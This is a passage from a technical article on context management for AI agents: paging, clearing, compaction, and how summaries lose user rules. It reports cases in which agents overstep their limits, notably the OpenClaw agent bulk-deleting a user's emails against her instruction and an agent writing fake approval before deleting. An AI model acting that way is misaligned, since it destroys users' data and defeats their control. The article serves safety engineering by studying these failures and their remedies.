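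Paging and storage help only if the agent requests the missing text, and agents often don't. Petrova and colleagues found no requests for a second page in their main set of logs, but this did not hold in two other sets. Fan and colleagues gave agents a tool for recalling older results that the harness had moved out of the context. In 36 of 64 settings, the agents never used it. Storing the results instead of permanently deleting them raised the success rate in 15 settings, lowered it in 14 and made no difference in three.

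The prompt can change this behaviour in some models. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents by asking them to act on a record that matched a description, when a second matching record could be on the next page. With an extra line in the prompt, six agents fetched the second page in 65% to 100% of runs. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, acted in none of the 52 runs when it had fetched the second record, but in 24 of the 28 when it hadn't. The same line mostly made 16 other agents less willing to act and hardly increased how often they fetched the page.

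It is therefore risky to let a deletion or payment depend on the agent's decision to read further. The harness can track which lists are incomplete and block irreversible actions that rely on them until the agent has the remaining records.

It also matters whether the first page includes the file the agent needs, more than where on the page the file appears. Petrova and colleagues used a keyword ranking to put that file at the top of the search results in at least 70% of tasks, up from 50%. Accuracy changed by less than three points in either direction for all five models, because they could usually find the file anywhere on the page. In a larger set of 500 tasks, the search missed the right file in 221, and neither ranking nor paging can recover a file that the search didn't find.

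### Choosing a method

The first thing to try is a narrower request, because a result with three fields instead of fifty may fit without any of these methods. If the result is still too long, the best method depends mainly on what the model has to do with it.

| Method | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut at a fixed length | Simple, and adequate for plain text whose important part is always at the start | Breaks structured data and can remove a whole field without notice |
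| Cut by whole records | Keeps the data valid and shows what is missing | The needed record may be among those left out |
| Return pages | Gives access to everything in pieces of known size | Many agents stop after the first page |
| Store and pass a reference | Uses very few tokens and gives the next tool the exact data | Doesn't help if the model has to read the data |
| Search with code | Handles inputs of millions of tokens and tasks that involve every record | Needs a sandbox and a model that writes good code, and costs vary widely |

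These methods can be combined. A sensible default is to pass short results to the model unchanged and save longer ones in full to a file. For a saved result, the model receives some whole records, the total count and the file's name. It can then search the file with code or pass it to another tool. With Oracle's 500 customer accounts, a short program could pick out the overdue ones and return perhaps a dozen names, keeping the rest of the records out of the context.

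## Shortening a long history

Storing large results outside the context slows the growth of the history but doesn't stop it. Every step still adds the model's message, a tool call and at least a short result, so an agent that works for long enough reaches the context limit. The harness can then make room in five ways.

| Method | What the model loses | Cost | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only recent turns | Everything older, including the original task unless the harness protects it | No extra model call | Chats in which each question stands alone |
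| Clear old tool results | The raw data behind earlier steps | No extra model call, but the next call makes less use of the cache | Agents that can fetch the same data again |
| Compact | Any detail that the summary leaves out | One long model call each time | Long tasks in which later steps build on earlier decisions |
| Save state to files and start a new session | Anything the agent didn't write down | Tokens for writing the files and reading them again | Projects with natural breaks, such as software features |
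| Split the work among several calls | The details of what other calls did | More calls, and a program to coordinate them | Tasks with a known structure, such as reviewing 40 files |

### Clearing, saving and splitting

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that removes the oldest tool results once the input passes a threshold. The API replaces each one with a placeholder that shows the model a result is missing. By default the tool calls stay, so the name of a file the model read is still in the context, and the model can read the file again. The agent can't recover the old result this way if the data has changed or if it shouldn't repeat the call.

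Clearing old results needs no summary, but it affects caching. Providers charge less for input that begins with the same text as an earlier call, and clearing a result changes the text from that point on. If a harness removed only the oldest result each time a 160,000-token history crossed the threshold, the provider would charge the full rate for nearly the whole history on every call. Anthropic recommends clearing enough at once to make up for the lost discount.

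Clearing also becomes less effective over time. Suppose an agent has 15,000 tokens of system prompt and tool definitions, and each step adds a 6,500-token result and 1,000 tokens of the model's own text. After 20 steps the input is 165,000 tokens. Clearing all but the latest three results reduces it to 54,500. Fifteen steps later, the same procedure leaves 69,500, because the model's own messages have continued to accumulate. Eventually the harness has to shorten those too. Tirmazi and colleagues report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines the two methods. It tries measures that need less computation, such as compressing large tool outputs, before it has a model write a summary.

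Saving state to files works best when the agent does it continually, because an agent that waits until the window is nearly full may have no room left to write. *Compaction*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing framework Inspect, describes a compromise in which Inspect warns a model that has a memory tool to save important content before compaction begins. Unlike a summary that the harness rewrites several times, a file keeps its exact wording until someone edits it, and a person can read it to check the agent's progress.

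Splitting the work avoids building up one long history. In the *LLM-as-Code* design, a program runs the loop, and a function keeps only a one-line summary of each finished call. The harness keeps the full record for debugging.

The input stays short only if each function makes a limited number of calls, because the summaries add up. A function that reviews 1,000 files and keeps 100 tokens about each accumulates 100,000 tokens. The paper also acknowledges that open-ended work, such as research with no fixed stages, may be better suited to an agent that chooses its own steps.

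### Compaction step by step

Compaction starts when the history reaches a token threshold. Anthropic's *Compaction* gave a default of 150,000 input tokens in May 2026, with a minimum of 50,000. OpenAI has a similar setting called compact_threshold, which its sample code sets to 200,000. Some harnesses instead set the threshold as a fraction of the context window, and Inspect and Docker's agent software both compact at 90% by default.

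The trigger has to leave some room in the window, because the model that writes the summary has to read the history first. OpenAI's separate compaction endpoint accepts only input that still fits in the model's window. With a 200,000-token window, a 90% trigger leaves 20,000 tokens free, and one large tool result could fill that space before compaction starts. Docker's software also compacts after an overflow, to recover from it.

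The harness also has to count the right tokens. Navid (2025) warns in *Automatic context compaction*, an Anthropic tutorial, that when caching is on, the usage report lists most of the history under a separate counter. A trigger based only on the ordinary input count may therefore fire too late.

Once the trigger fires, the harness runs any outstanding tool calls, because Anthropic's API can't compact a conversation that ends with an unanswered call. It then sends the history to the model and requests a summary. Under Anthropic's default prompt, the summary should include anything that would help the model continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." A longer prompt in Navid's tutorial adds the user's constraints, the paths of changed files, the reasons for decisions, approaches that failed, and promises made to the user.

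Developers can write their own summary prompt, but in Anthropic's API it completely replaces the default. One of Anthropic's examples asks the model to focus on code snippets, variable names and technical decisions. A developer who copies it loses the default prompt's request for next steps. Inspect treats a nearly identical sentence as an addition to its instructions, so the same text can produce a different summary there.

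When a request includes tools, the model occasionally calls one instead of summarizing the history, and Anthropic's API returns a compaction block with no content. Anthropic's solution is to tell the model explicitly not to call tools. It is also safer for the harness to check that it has a summary before deleting its own copy of the history.

The system prompt and tool definitions survive because the harness sends them with every request. By default, Anthropic's summary replaces the entire conversation, so the user's original request survives only as the model's description of it. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends a newer method, compaction on demand, in which the developer's program controls when to compact and can keep recent turns word for word. A rule from the middle of the session is not guaranteed to survive word for word unless the harness stores it separately and adds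 it back.

The new input then consists of the system prompt and tool definitions, the summary, the recent turns and any new message. OpenAI's endpoint returns an encrypted summary, sometimes with items from the old history, and the developer has to pass on all of this. If a developer adds a tool partway through a conversation, OpenAI's automatic compaction keeps it, but a compaction that the developer requests with an explicit trigger drops it.

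Anthropic's summaries are in plain text, so a developer can open one and look for a particular file name or decision. With OpenAI's encrypted summary, the developer can only test the model afterwards to find out which details were kept.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. An agent has a 200,000-token window and compacts at 80%, or 160,000 tokens. After compaction, its input contains:

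| Part | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Fixed text (system prompt and tool definitions) | 15,000 |
| Summary | 8,000 |
| Recent turns, word for word | 20,000 |
| Total | 43,000 |

This leaves 117,000 tokens before the next trigger. If each step adds 7,500 tokens, the number of steps that fit is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{160{,}000 - 43{,}000}{7{,}500} \right\rfloor = 15$$

The 16th step brings the input to 163,000 tokens and triggers another compaction. Without the recent turns, 18 steps would fit instead of 15. Keeping those turns is probably worth losing three steps if the agent would otherwise have to reread the files it was working on.

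The session starts without a summary, so the first compaction comes after step 20. In an 80-step job, the others come after steps 36, 52 and 68. Anything the agent learned in the first few steps therefore has to be included in all four summaries to be available at the end.

The saving depends heavily on caching. The table compares this agent with one that keeps its whole history in a million-token window. It uses the prices that Tirmazi and colleagues give for Claude Fable 5, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and an assumed price for cached input of a tenth of the normal rate. It includes the cost of the four summaries but not of the agent's ordinary output, which is the same in both cases.

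| | Whole history | With compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens over 80 steps | 24.9 million | 8.2 million |
| Cost without caching | $249 | $83 |
| Cost with ideal caching | $30 | $16 |

Compaction cuts the bill by two-thirds without caching and by about half with it. The agent also has to wait for each summary. At the 65 tokens per second that Tirmazi and colleagues give for Fable 5, writing an 8,000-token summary takes about two minutes. Anthropic's on-demand compaction lets the agent keep working while the API writes the summary in the background.

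### Summaries of summaries

Each later compaction starts from the previous summary, so details can disappear in stages. In Navid's demonstration, an agent processed five customer support tickets and compacted twice. The first summary included the tracking number that one customer had reported as invalid and the agent's offer to pass on another customer's new address. The second summary still listed both tickets but omitted the tracking number and the offer.

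Neither loss mattered, because the agent had already finished those tickets. But if the second customer had written back with a new address, the agent would have had no record in its context of its offer to pass the address on. OpenAI's Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

The harness could avoid this by writing a fresh summary from the full record every time. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, with Fable 5, each 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes to write. Caching could reduce the cost of the input, but not the $5 for the output or the time needed to generate it. Most agents therefore build on the previous summary instead.

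### What a summary cannot keep

In *Context Compaction Theory*, published in August 2026, Tirmazi and colleagues ask how short a summary can be and still be enough to answer certain questions. They describe compaction as two games. In both, the harness has to shorten the history before it receives the next question.

In the selection game, the history consists of separate items, such as messages or tool results, and the harness keeps some of them within a fixed budget and discards the others. In the generation game, the harness can write any text that fits the budget. Truncation and clearing are forms of selection, and a model's summary is a form of generation. The best possible generation method is always at least as good as the best selection method, because generation can include copying the selected items word for word.

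The main theorem links the generation game to a well-studied problem called one-way communication. Alice has some data and sends Bob a single message. Bob then receives a question and has to answer it from the message alone. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that the shortest summary sufficient to answer a set of questions at a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message Bob would need to do the same. Any proven minimum length for Bob's message is therefore also a minimum for the summary, no matter how good the model is.

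They also prove that generation sometimes needs much less space than selection. Suppose there are 1,024 possible items, each with a 10-bit name, and the question is which of them appeared in the history. A generation method can send a 1,024-bit checklist, with one bit for each item. A selection method has to keep the items themselves, which can take up to 10,240 bits. For n possible items, selection can take log₂ n times as much space.

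Some questions leave little room for compression of any kind. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of an agent that has listed the outside software packages a project uses. Later, a user asks whether any of them appear on a list of packages with known security flaws. Because that list could name any package, the summary has to identify the project's packages exactly. If there are N of them out of U possible packages, this takes at least

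$$\log_2 \binom{U}{N} \ge N \log_2 \frac{U}{N}$$

bits. For 1,000 packages out of about a million, the lower bound on the right is about 10,000 bits, while a plain list of 20-bit identifiers takes 20,000. The best conceivable summary could save at most about half the space, and a model writing ordinary English is unlikely to come close.

This limit applies only when the model has to answer from the summary alone. If the harness saves the package list to a file the agent can search, the agent can look up packages the summary left out. Exact lists, identifiers and numbers therefore belong in files, with their locations noted in the summary.

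The theory has other limits. It shows how much information a summary must contain, but a language model may be unable to carry out a method that is possible in principle. It covers a single compaction, although further ones can only lose more information. It doesn't cover an adversary who reads the summary and then chooses a question that can't be answered from it.

### Testing Anthropic's compaction

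Tirmazi and colleagues also tested Anthropic's compaction service with Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the conversation and had the service compact it. In the prompt, they told the model that it would have to say whether particular addresses had been on the list. Then they asked 200 questions, half about addresses on the list and half about others from the same dataset, and repeated the experiment three times.

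After compaction, the model was wrong 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the time, no better than guessing. With the full list in the context, it was wrong only 2% of the time, so the compaction caused the errors. The summaries described the kinds of address on the list and included a statement that the model couldn't store them all.

For comparison, the researchers calculated the error rate of a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that can test whether an item is probably in a set. With B bits for N items, and half the questions about items outside the set, the expected error rate is

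$$\frac{1}{2}\,e^{-(\ln 2)^2 B/N}$$

The summaries contained only about 14,000 bits, less than one bit per address. A Bloom filter of that size would have been wrong only about a third of the time. With 150,000 bits, or about 19 kilobytes, its calculated error rate is 0.4%.

The test shows that a summary can keep the general character of a list while losing nearly every entry. It doesn't show how often such loss matters in practice, because few agents need to remember 15,000 arbitrary addresses. Tirmazi and colleagues tested one service, one model and one kind of question, and they note that a different prompt or model might do better.

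### Comparing success and cost

Choosing between compaction and clearing requires measuring how often the agent completes the task and what the whole run costs. Navid's demonstration measures tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used 113,507 tokens to process five tickets without compaction and 75,083 with it, a reduction of 34%.

The cost saving was probably smaller. Compaction reduced the input by 37%, but the two summaries helped raise the output by 41%. If output costs five times as much as input, the run with compaction was about 24% cheaper. With ideal caching at a tenth of the input price, the run without compaction would have been roughly 15% cheaper. Its history never exceeded 11,000 tokens, so there was little to gain from shortening it. Navid set the trigger at 5,000 tokens for the demonstration and suggests 100,000 to 150,000 for tasks that depend on a lot of earlier detail.

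The demonstration provides even less evidence about success. Navid ran each version once, and the two runs processed different tickets. Both agents reported that they had finished all five tickets, and Navid concludes that compaction preserved quality, but nobody scored the replies to the customers.

Neither this demonstration nor the web address test included a run in which the harness cleared old tool results without writing a summary, so they can't show whether a summary is worth the extra model call. Anthropic calls compaction the primary strategy for long conversations and clearing an option for more specialised needs, but its guide to context windows gives no success rates or costs for either.

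The experiment by Fan and colleagues on coding agents offers a little indirect evidence for clearing. Letting the agents retrieve removed tool results raised the success rate about as often as it lowered it, which suggests that the agents often didn't need those results. But the experiment compared two ways of removing results, and the agents frequently ignored the retrieval tool.

A fair comparison would run the same model on the same tasks several times under each method, with the same trigger. The cost would include generating the summaries, processing input that no longer matches the cache, and repeating tool calls whose results the agent has lost. The tasks would need to be long enough for several compactions, and some later steps would need to depend on early details. Independent support tickets make almost any method look good, because the agent rarely needs anything from a ticket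 it has already closed.

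## Instructions lost when the history is shortened

A standing instruction is a rule that someone gives once and that applies to every later step, such as "don't delete anything until I confirm". It may be only a dozen tokens long and often comes near the start of a session, but the agent needs it until the end, so a summary can't leave it out harmlessly the way it can leave out a closed support ticket.

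### The OpenClaw inbox case

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had used it on a small test inbox for weeks. In February 2026 she asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue's messages from her phone didn't stop it, so she ran to her Mac mini and killed the processes. Her post about the incident drew close to 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

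Willison (2026) describes the screenshots that Yue posted. They show the agent's commands, one with the comment "Get ALL remaining old stuff and nuke it", and Yue's messages in between. All of this evidence comes from Yue. PC Gamer raises the possibility that none of it is real, although she had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her.

Yue's explanation for the deletions is plausible but unconfirmed. She wrote that her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and that the compaction lost her instruction. This would explain why the same workflow had succeeded for weeks on an inbox too small to trigger compaction. Later accounts such as TechRadar's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt* repeat her explanation as fact, but they don't reproduce the summary or the exact input to the model, and only those could settle the question. Windows Central's *Meta's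 safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when someone suggested other instructions might have told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find, but added, "Maybe I missed something."

The agent's confession also doesn't show whether the original instruction was still in its context. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, and it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question contained the rule, so the model could have given that answer even if the original instruction was gone.

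### Why the stop messages failed too

Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. These probably had no effect because of how OpenClaw handled incoming messages. The loss of an old instruction can't be the reason, because these were the newest messages in the session.

OpenClaw aborted a run if the entire message was a stop word. The older tests in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* cover only single words such as "stop", "abort" and "wait". None of Yue's three messages matched. Version 2026.2.24, released shortly after the incident, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list of stop phrases. According to OpenClaw's *Changelog* (2026), the change was meant to catch emergency stop messages "more reliably".

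OpenClaw treated anything else as an ordinary message, and earlier versions held ordinary messages by default until the current run ended. If Yue's copy was set up that way, the model received nothing from her while it was deleting. The newer default passes a message into the running session, but OpenClaw's *Steering queue* explains that this does not interrupt a tool call already in progress. One command in Yue's screenshots carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". A single command like that can delete hundreds of emails before the model's next step.

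A better summary might have prevented the deletions, but it would not have helped Yue stop them. The harness has to carry out an emergency stop itself, without waiting for the model to read the command.

### Repeating the case under test conditions

In the preprint *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the inbox task with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They filled a mailbox with 460 emails totaling about 157,000 tokens and set compaction to start at 100,000 tokens. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act until told to. Nothing in the harness prevented the agent from deleting an email. After the compaction, a scripted user told the agent to carry on, using phrases such as "Keep going", but never approved a deletion.

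| Stage | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated in the first new message | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions, even though the summary prompt, which OpenClaw also uses, has a section for constraints and preferences. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it kept the rule (8%).

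Wang and colleagues made 20 runs up to the point of compaction and continued each one with five different phrases, so the zero in the first row comes from only 20 separate runs. If the agent had a 10% chance of deleting something before compaction in each run, 20 runs would still pass without a deletion about 12% of the time. The later rise is large enough that compaction probably caused most of it, but the rates are rough estimates.

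The 13 failures after a reminder are the most worrying, because the agent had just received the rule again. In one session it wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and went on to delete eight emails.

### How often a summary keeps the rule

Wang and colleagues then tested more rules and more summarisers. They wrote 15 rules, including "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf" and an instruction to use metric units. They inserted each rule into the first user message of 50 long chats, 50 histories of agents using tools and 50 research sessions. Most histories had about 100,000 tokens, but those for GPT-5.4-mini had 220,000. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still contained the rule. A person labelled 50 of the summaries without seeing GPT-5.4's judgements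 and agreed with it on all 50.

On average, 17% of the rules survived. That average covers eight methods in three settings, with results from 0% to 98%. Two of the methods don't write summaries at all: one keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes individual words. They kept almost none of the rules. The other six kept these shares:

| Summariser and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
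|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini averages 50% and the open-weight models 9%, so the overall figure depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. The chat test is also harder than ordinary use, because each long chat joined about 128 separate conversations on related topics, and a summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first one as out of date. But the research histories for the open-weight models were single, unbroken sessions, and those models still kept less than a fifth of the rules.

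Wang and colleagues added an instruction to preserve every lasting constraint, which helped, but not enough. On the chats, gpt-oss-120b rose from 1.3% to 24.8% and Qwen3 from 3.3% to 37.6%.

Rules that people wrote survived little better in this study. Wang and colleagues took 126 rules from software bug reports, along with the sessions in which coding agents had worked on those reports. No method of shortening the history kept more than 28.6% of the rules. Even keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, because agents sometimes repeated a rule as they worked.

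*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions on how to work and exclusions such as "don't touch X" six times more often than requirements for what to build. An agent can often work out from the files on disk what it is building, but not which folder the user wanted left alone.

The same paper found that task scores barely changed when the harness forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. A developer who checks only whether the agent finishes its tasks could therefore not notice that it has lost rules.

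### Length, position and wording

Rules survived more often in short histories. With tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90%, and it fell as the histories grew to 100,000. The summaries hardly grew. Three of the summarisers averaged between about 350 and 860 tokens for the longest histories, so ten times as much material had to fit into roughly the same space. Compacting earlier might therefore protect rules, but it also means compacting more often, and each compaction could lose a rule. Wang and colleagues measured only single compactions, so their results don't show which effect is stronger over a whole session.

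Position made a large difference as well. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt on tool-use histories:

| Position of the rule | 50,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle | 70% | 57% |
| Latest user message | 81% | 80% |

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the distance between a rule and the request for a summary, which comes at the end of the history. The table fits this explanation, since halving the history brings an early rule much closer to the request but leaves a late one as close as it was. People tend to give their rules at the start, farthest from the request.

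Users can make a rule a little more likely to be retained. Introducing it with "This is an important constraint:" raised retention from 24% to 38% in the same setting, and saying that it applied to the rest of the session helped about as much. Combining the two was barely better than using either alone. Repeating the rule also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions, but few users would be willing to do that.

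### Whether the agent then breaks the rule

A missing rule matters only if the agent would behave differently with it. Wang and colleagues tested this by having the model choose between two answers after each history, such as emailing Sarah or showing the user a draft first. Because this choice doesn't closely resemble agent work, they also let the model respond freely, with real tool definitions, for six of the rules. The table compares the two tests on those six rules, excluding free responses that the judge couldn't classify.

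| What the model received | Chose the right answer | Complied when acting freely |
|---|---|---|
| Full history without the rule | 43.3% | 27.8% |
| Full history with the rule | 66.0% | 73.4% |
| Summary of the history with the rule | 49.3% | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the rule added at the end | 97.0% | 99.7% |

To express how much of a rule's effect survived, Wang and colleagues compare the gain in compliance after compaction with the largest gain available:

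$$\text{effective retention} = \frac{c_{\text{summary}} - c_{\text{no rule}}}{c_{\text{rule at end}} - c_{\text{no rule}}}$$

Here c is the share of compliant responses. The result is 11.2% for the two-answer questions and 5.5% for free responses, so the artificial two-answer format seems to have understated the loss.

The table also shows that the model can break a rule even when the whole history is kept. With the rule still in its original place, about 100,000 tokens back, the model acting freely broke it about a quarter of the time. It almost never broke the rule when given a short summary with the rule at the end. In this test, losing the old text was much less of a problem than having the rule far away or missing, and adding the rule back after compaction worked better than not compacting.

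### Workplace rules and safety norms

In *Governance Decay*, a June preprint, Chen (2026) tested whether agents would take forbidden actions. In each test, an agent received a rule, then a series of harmless tasks, then a request it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A typical rule prohibited email to anyone outside the company, and the later request was to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program, rather than a model, checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect.

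The figures below come from the main experiment, which ran each of seven models 27 times in each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 runs.

| Model | No rule | Rule in the full history | Rule given, then compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
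| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek did what the rule forbade in 16 runs after compaction and in 10 runs with no rule. That difference could easily be chance. The evidence for the overall rise in violations, from 0% to 30%, is much stronger. A repeat on five of the models, with twice as many runs for each, found a rise of 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

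Violations rose by 50 points for five local rules but by only 6 points for four general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. The local rules covered outside email, the language of messages, the channel for reports, the region for software deployment and a spending limit of $100. Models often refuse to break such safety norms even without a rule in the context. The violation figures count broken rules, not missing ones, so the summaries may have dropped the safety norms just as often. A company that tests its agent only on obviously dangerous requests could easily conclude that compaction is harmless.

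Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short. When the limit was 300 words, 88% of the rules survived and the agents broke 7% of them. At 15 words, survival fell to 23% and violations rose to 28%. Few real harnesses limit summaries to 15 words, so the headline rate of 30% may be too high for agents allowed longer summaries. But the histories were also short. One uncompacted history had only 5,900 tokens, and Wang and colleagues found heavy losses with longer summaries of much longer histories.

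The harness can also affect whether a model follows a rule after compaction. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction in the main experiment, but it broke one in 70% of 20 runs when Chen used the summariser from LangMem, LangChain's memory library. A harness that kept only the newest messages lost the rule every time, and DeepSeek broke it in all 20 runs. Keeping the oldest turn along with the newest ones prevented all violations in Chen's tests, but only because the rule was in the oldest turn. This method wouldn't have kept the message about the auditors' folder, which the manager sent a minute into the task.

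### The summariser and the acting model

Chen edited summaries by hand to check that the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left it out and in none when Chen put it back. The model also obeyed the rule when given the uncompacted 5,900-token history, so context rot is an unlikely explanation.

Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it, using the five local rules and 15 runs for each pair. These are the violation rates:

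| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Every model did well with GLM's summaries, but GLM did badly with other models' summaries, so its perfect score in the main experiment seems to reflect how it writes summaries more than how well it obeys rules. The acting model also matters, since DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 93% of DeepSeek's own runs and 33% of Claude's. Chen's conclusion that the summariser drives the failure and the agent does not therefore goes too far. Averaged over the table, changing the summariser moves the violation rate by about 51 percentage points, and changing the acting model moves it by about 26. A developer who has a cheaper model write the summaries should test whether that model loses rules, even if the main agent is reliable.

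The rule's place in the input mattered even more than the choice of model. On three models, compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in the system prompt, which the harness sends unchanged with every call. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule came from the user, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it arrived in a tool result. An operator who knows a rule in advance should therefore put it in the system prompt, but a user who thinks of one halfway through a session usually can't put it there.

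After deleting Yue's emails, OpenClaw wrote her rule to a file called MEMORY.md. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* says that such entries effectively survive compaction. They survive only if the harness reloads the file afterwards. Chen's result for memory entries shows that an entry that exists only in the history is as easy to lose as anything else there.

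### Repeated compaction

Long sessions compact more than once, and a rule has to get through every time. If it has a probability p of surviving each compaction, and the compactions are independent, the probability that it survives n of them is

$$P_n = p^n$$

If a rule has a 90% chance of being kept in each compaction, it has an 81% chance of remaining after two compactions and a 59% chance after five. The 80-step agent in the earlier example compacted its history four times, so a rule from the first few steps would have a 66% chance of remaining at the end.

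Chen found a steeper decline, with the violation rate rising from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction. If the agents obeyed every rule still in the summary, no more than 22% of the rules can have survived, or at most 68% per round. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested 20 agent configurations over five rounds, each of which halved the text, and found that every model family lost constraints.

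Real compactions are unlikely to be independent, however. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent received ten made-up facts, such as a rollback deadline, in a file that the researchers then deleted. One of the agent's searches happened to bring the facts back into its context. The next two summaries contained all ten, but all ten were gone after one more compaction. If each fact had survived or disappeared independently, they would probably have disappeared a few at a time. Rules that share a paragraph may also disappear together, so finding one rule in a summary is weak evidence that any of them will survive the next compaction.

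Sources also disagree about whether later compactions do more harm than earlier ones. Under the formula, the first compaction removes the most rules because that is when the most rules are present. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that mistakes in the agent's work grow faster than the number of compactions, because an error in one summary affects the next. Both could be true, since a single lost rule can lead to many bad decisions.

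### Pinning a rule and extracting it automatically

The obvious remedy, which Chen calls constraint pinning, is to keep the rule out of the text that the model summarises. The harness copies the rule into a separate store that is not compacted, then adds it back word for word after compaction. It also checks at each step that the new context still contains the rule.

In Chen's main experiment, pinning brought violations back to 0% on all seven models. The pinned text was about 47 tokens long, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history, so 20 rules of that length would add fewer than 1,000 tokens to a call. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. In a test of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, they completed 99% with a pinned rule and 90% with the rule in an ordinary history.

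A harness can pin a rule only if it can identify and quote the rule. An operator can mark the rules in a policy document, but users mention theirs in passing. Wang and colleagues therefore had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting rule to a list, which the harness put after the summary. Because the model read one message at a time, it never had to find a rule among 100,000 tokens of other text.

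This extractor caught 90% of the rules in the chats, 94% in the tool-use histories and 95% in the research sessions. Adding its list to the summaries raised compliance on the two-answer questions by about 40 points, to between 93% and 96%. Reading the user messages took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history. The extractor was weakest on rules about what the agent may do, such as not sending email. It missed 17% of these in the chats, though they are the most important rules for an agent with access to someone's email.

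The extractor could also miss some rules because its prompt limits it to instructions that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later, and has it discard doubtful cases. All 15 test rules apply to a whole session, but the manager's request to leave "scans-2019" alone applies to one task, and so, arguably, does Yue's instruction to wait. An extractor for an agent that can delete things should probably keep such instructions too, even if that makes the list longer.

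Rules also expire, but the extractor that Wang and colleagues describe adds rules to the list and has no step for removing them. If a user says "wait for my approval" and later "fine, delete them", the list still contains the first message and may not contain the second. The auditors needed their folder only until Friday, and a shortened entry that left out the date would keep the agent from ever deleting it. It is safer to store the user's exact words, with the time of the message and anything the user says later to change or cancel the rule.

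A growing list of pinned rules may eventually exceed the space set aside for it. The method in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* labels the rules when they first arrive, checks the text after each compaction, and reports the result as unsafe if the pinned items don't fit. Removing any one of these three parts left the agents with less than half of their constraints. A harness that lacks such a check and silently cuts the pinned list to fit will lose instructions again.

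Finally, an agent can break a rule that is in its context. Chen's pinned agents never did so in the main experiment, although some did in separate tests designed to defeat pinning. The inbox agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions after the user had restated the rule. The results may differ because Chen's agents had to make a single decision, while the inbox agent could work through up to another 100,000 tokens after one reminder. A harness can keep the pinned rules recent by moving them to the end of the input on every call, which takes a few dozen tokens. For deletions and payments, it should also require approval through a check outside the model, which still works if the model ignores the rule.

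## Overflow caused on purpose

The overflows described so far were accidental. Yue's happened because the inbox was large. But anyone who knows an email address can fill its inbox, and outsiders can also lengthen the web pages, support tickets and shared documents that agents read. Overflow becomes a security problem when someone who shouldn't control an agent can decide how much text it has to read.

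### What an attacker gains from volume

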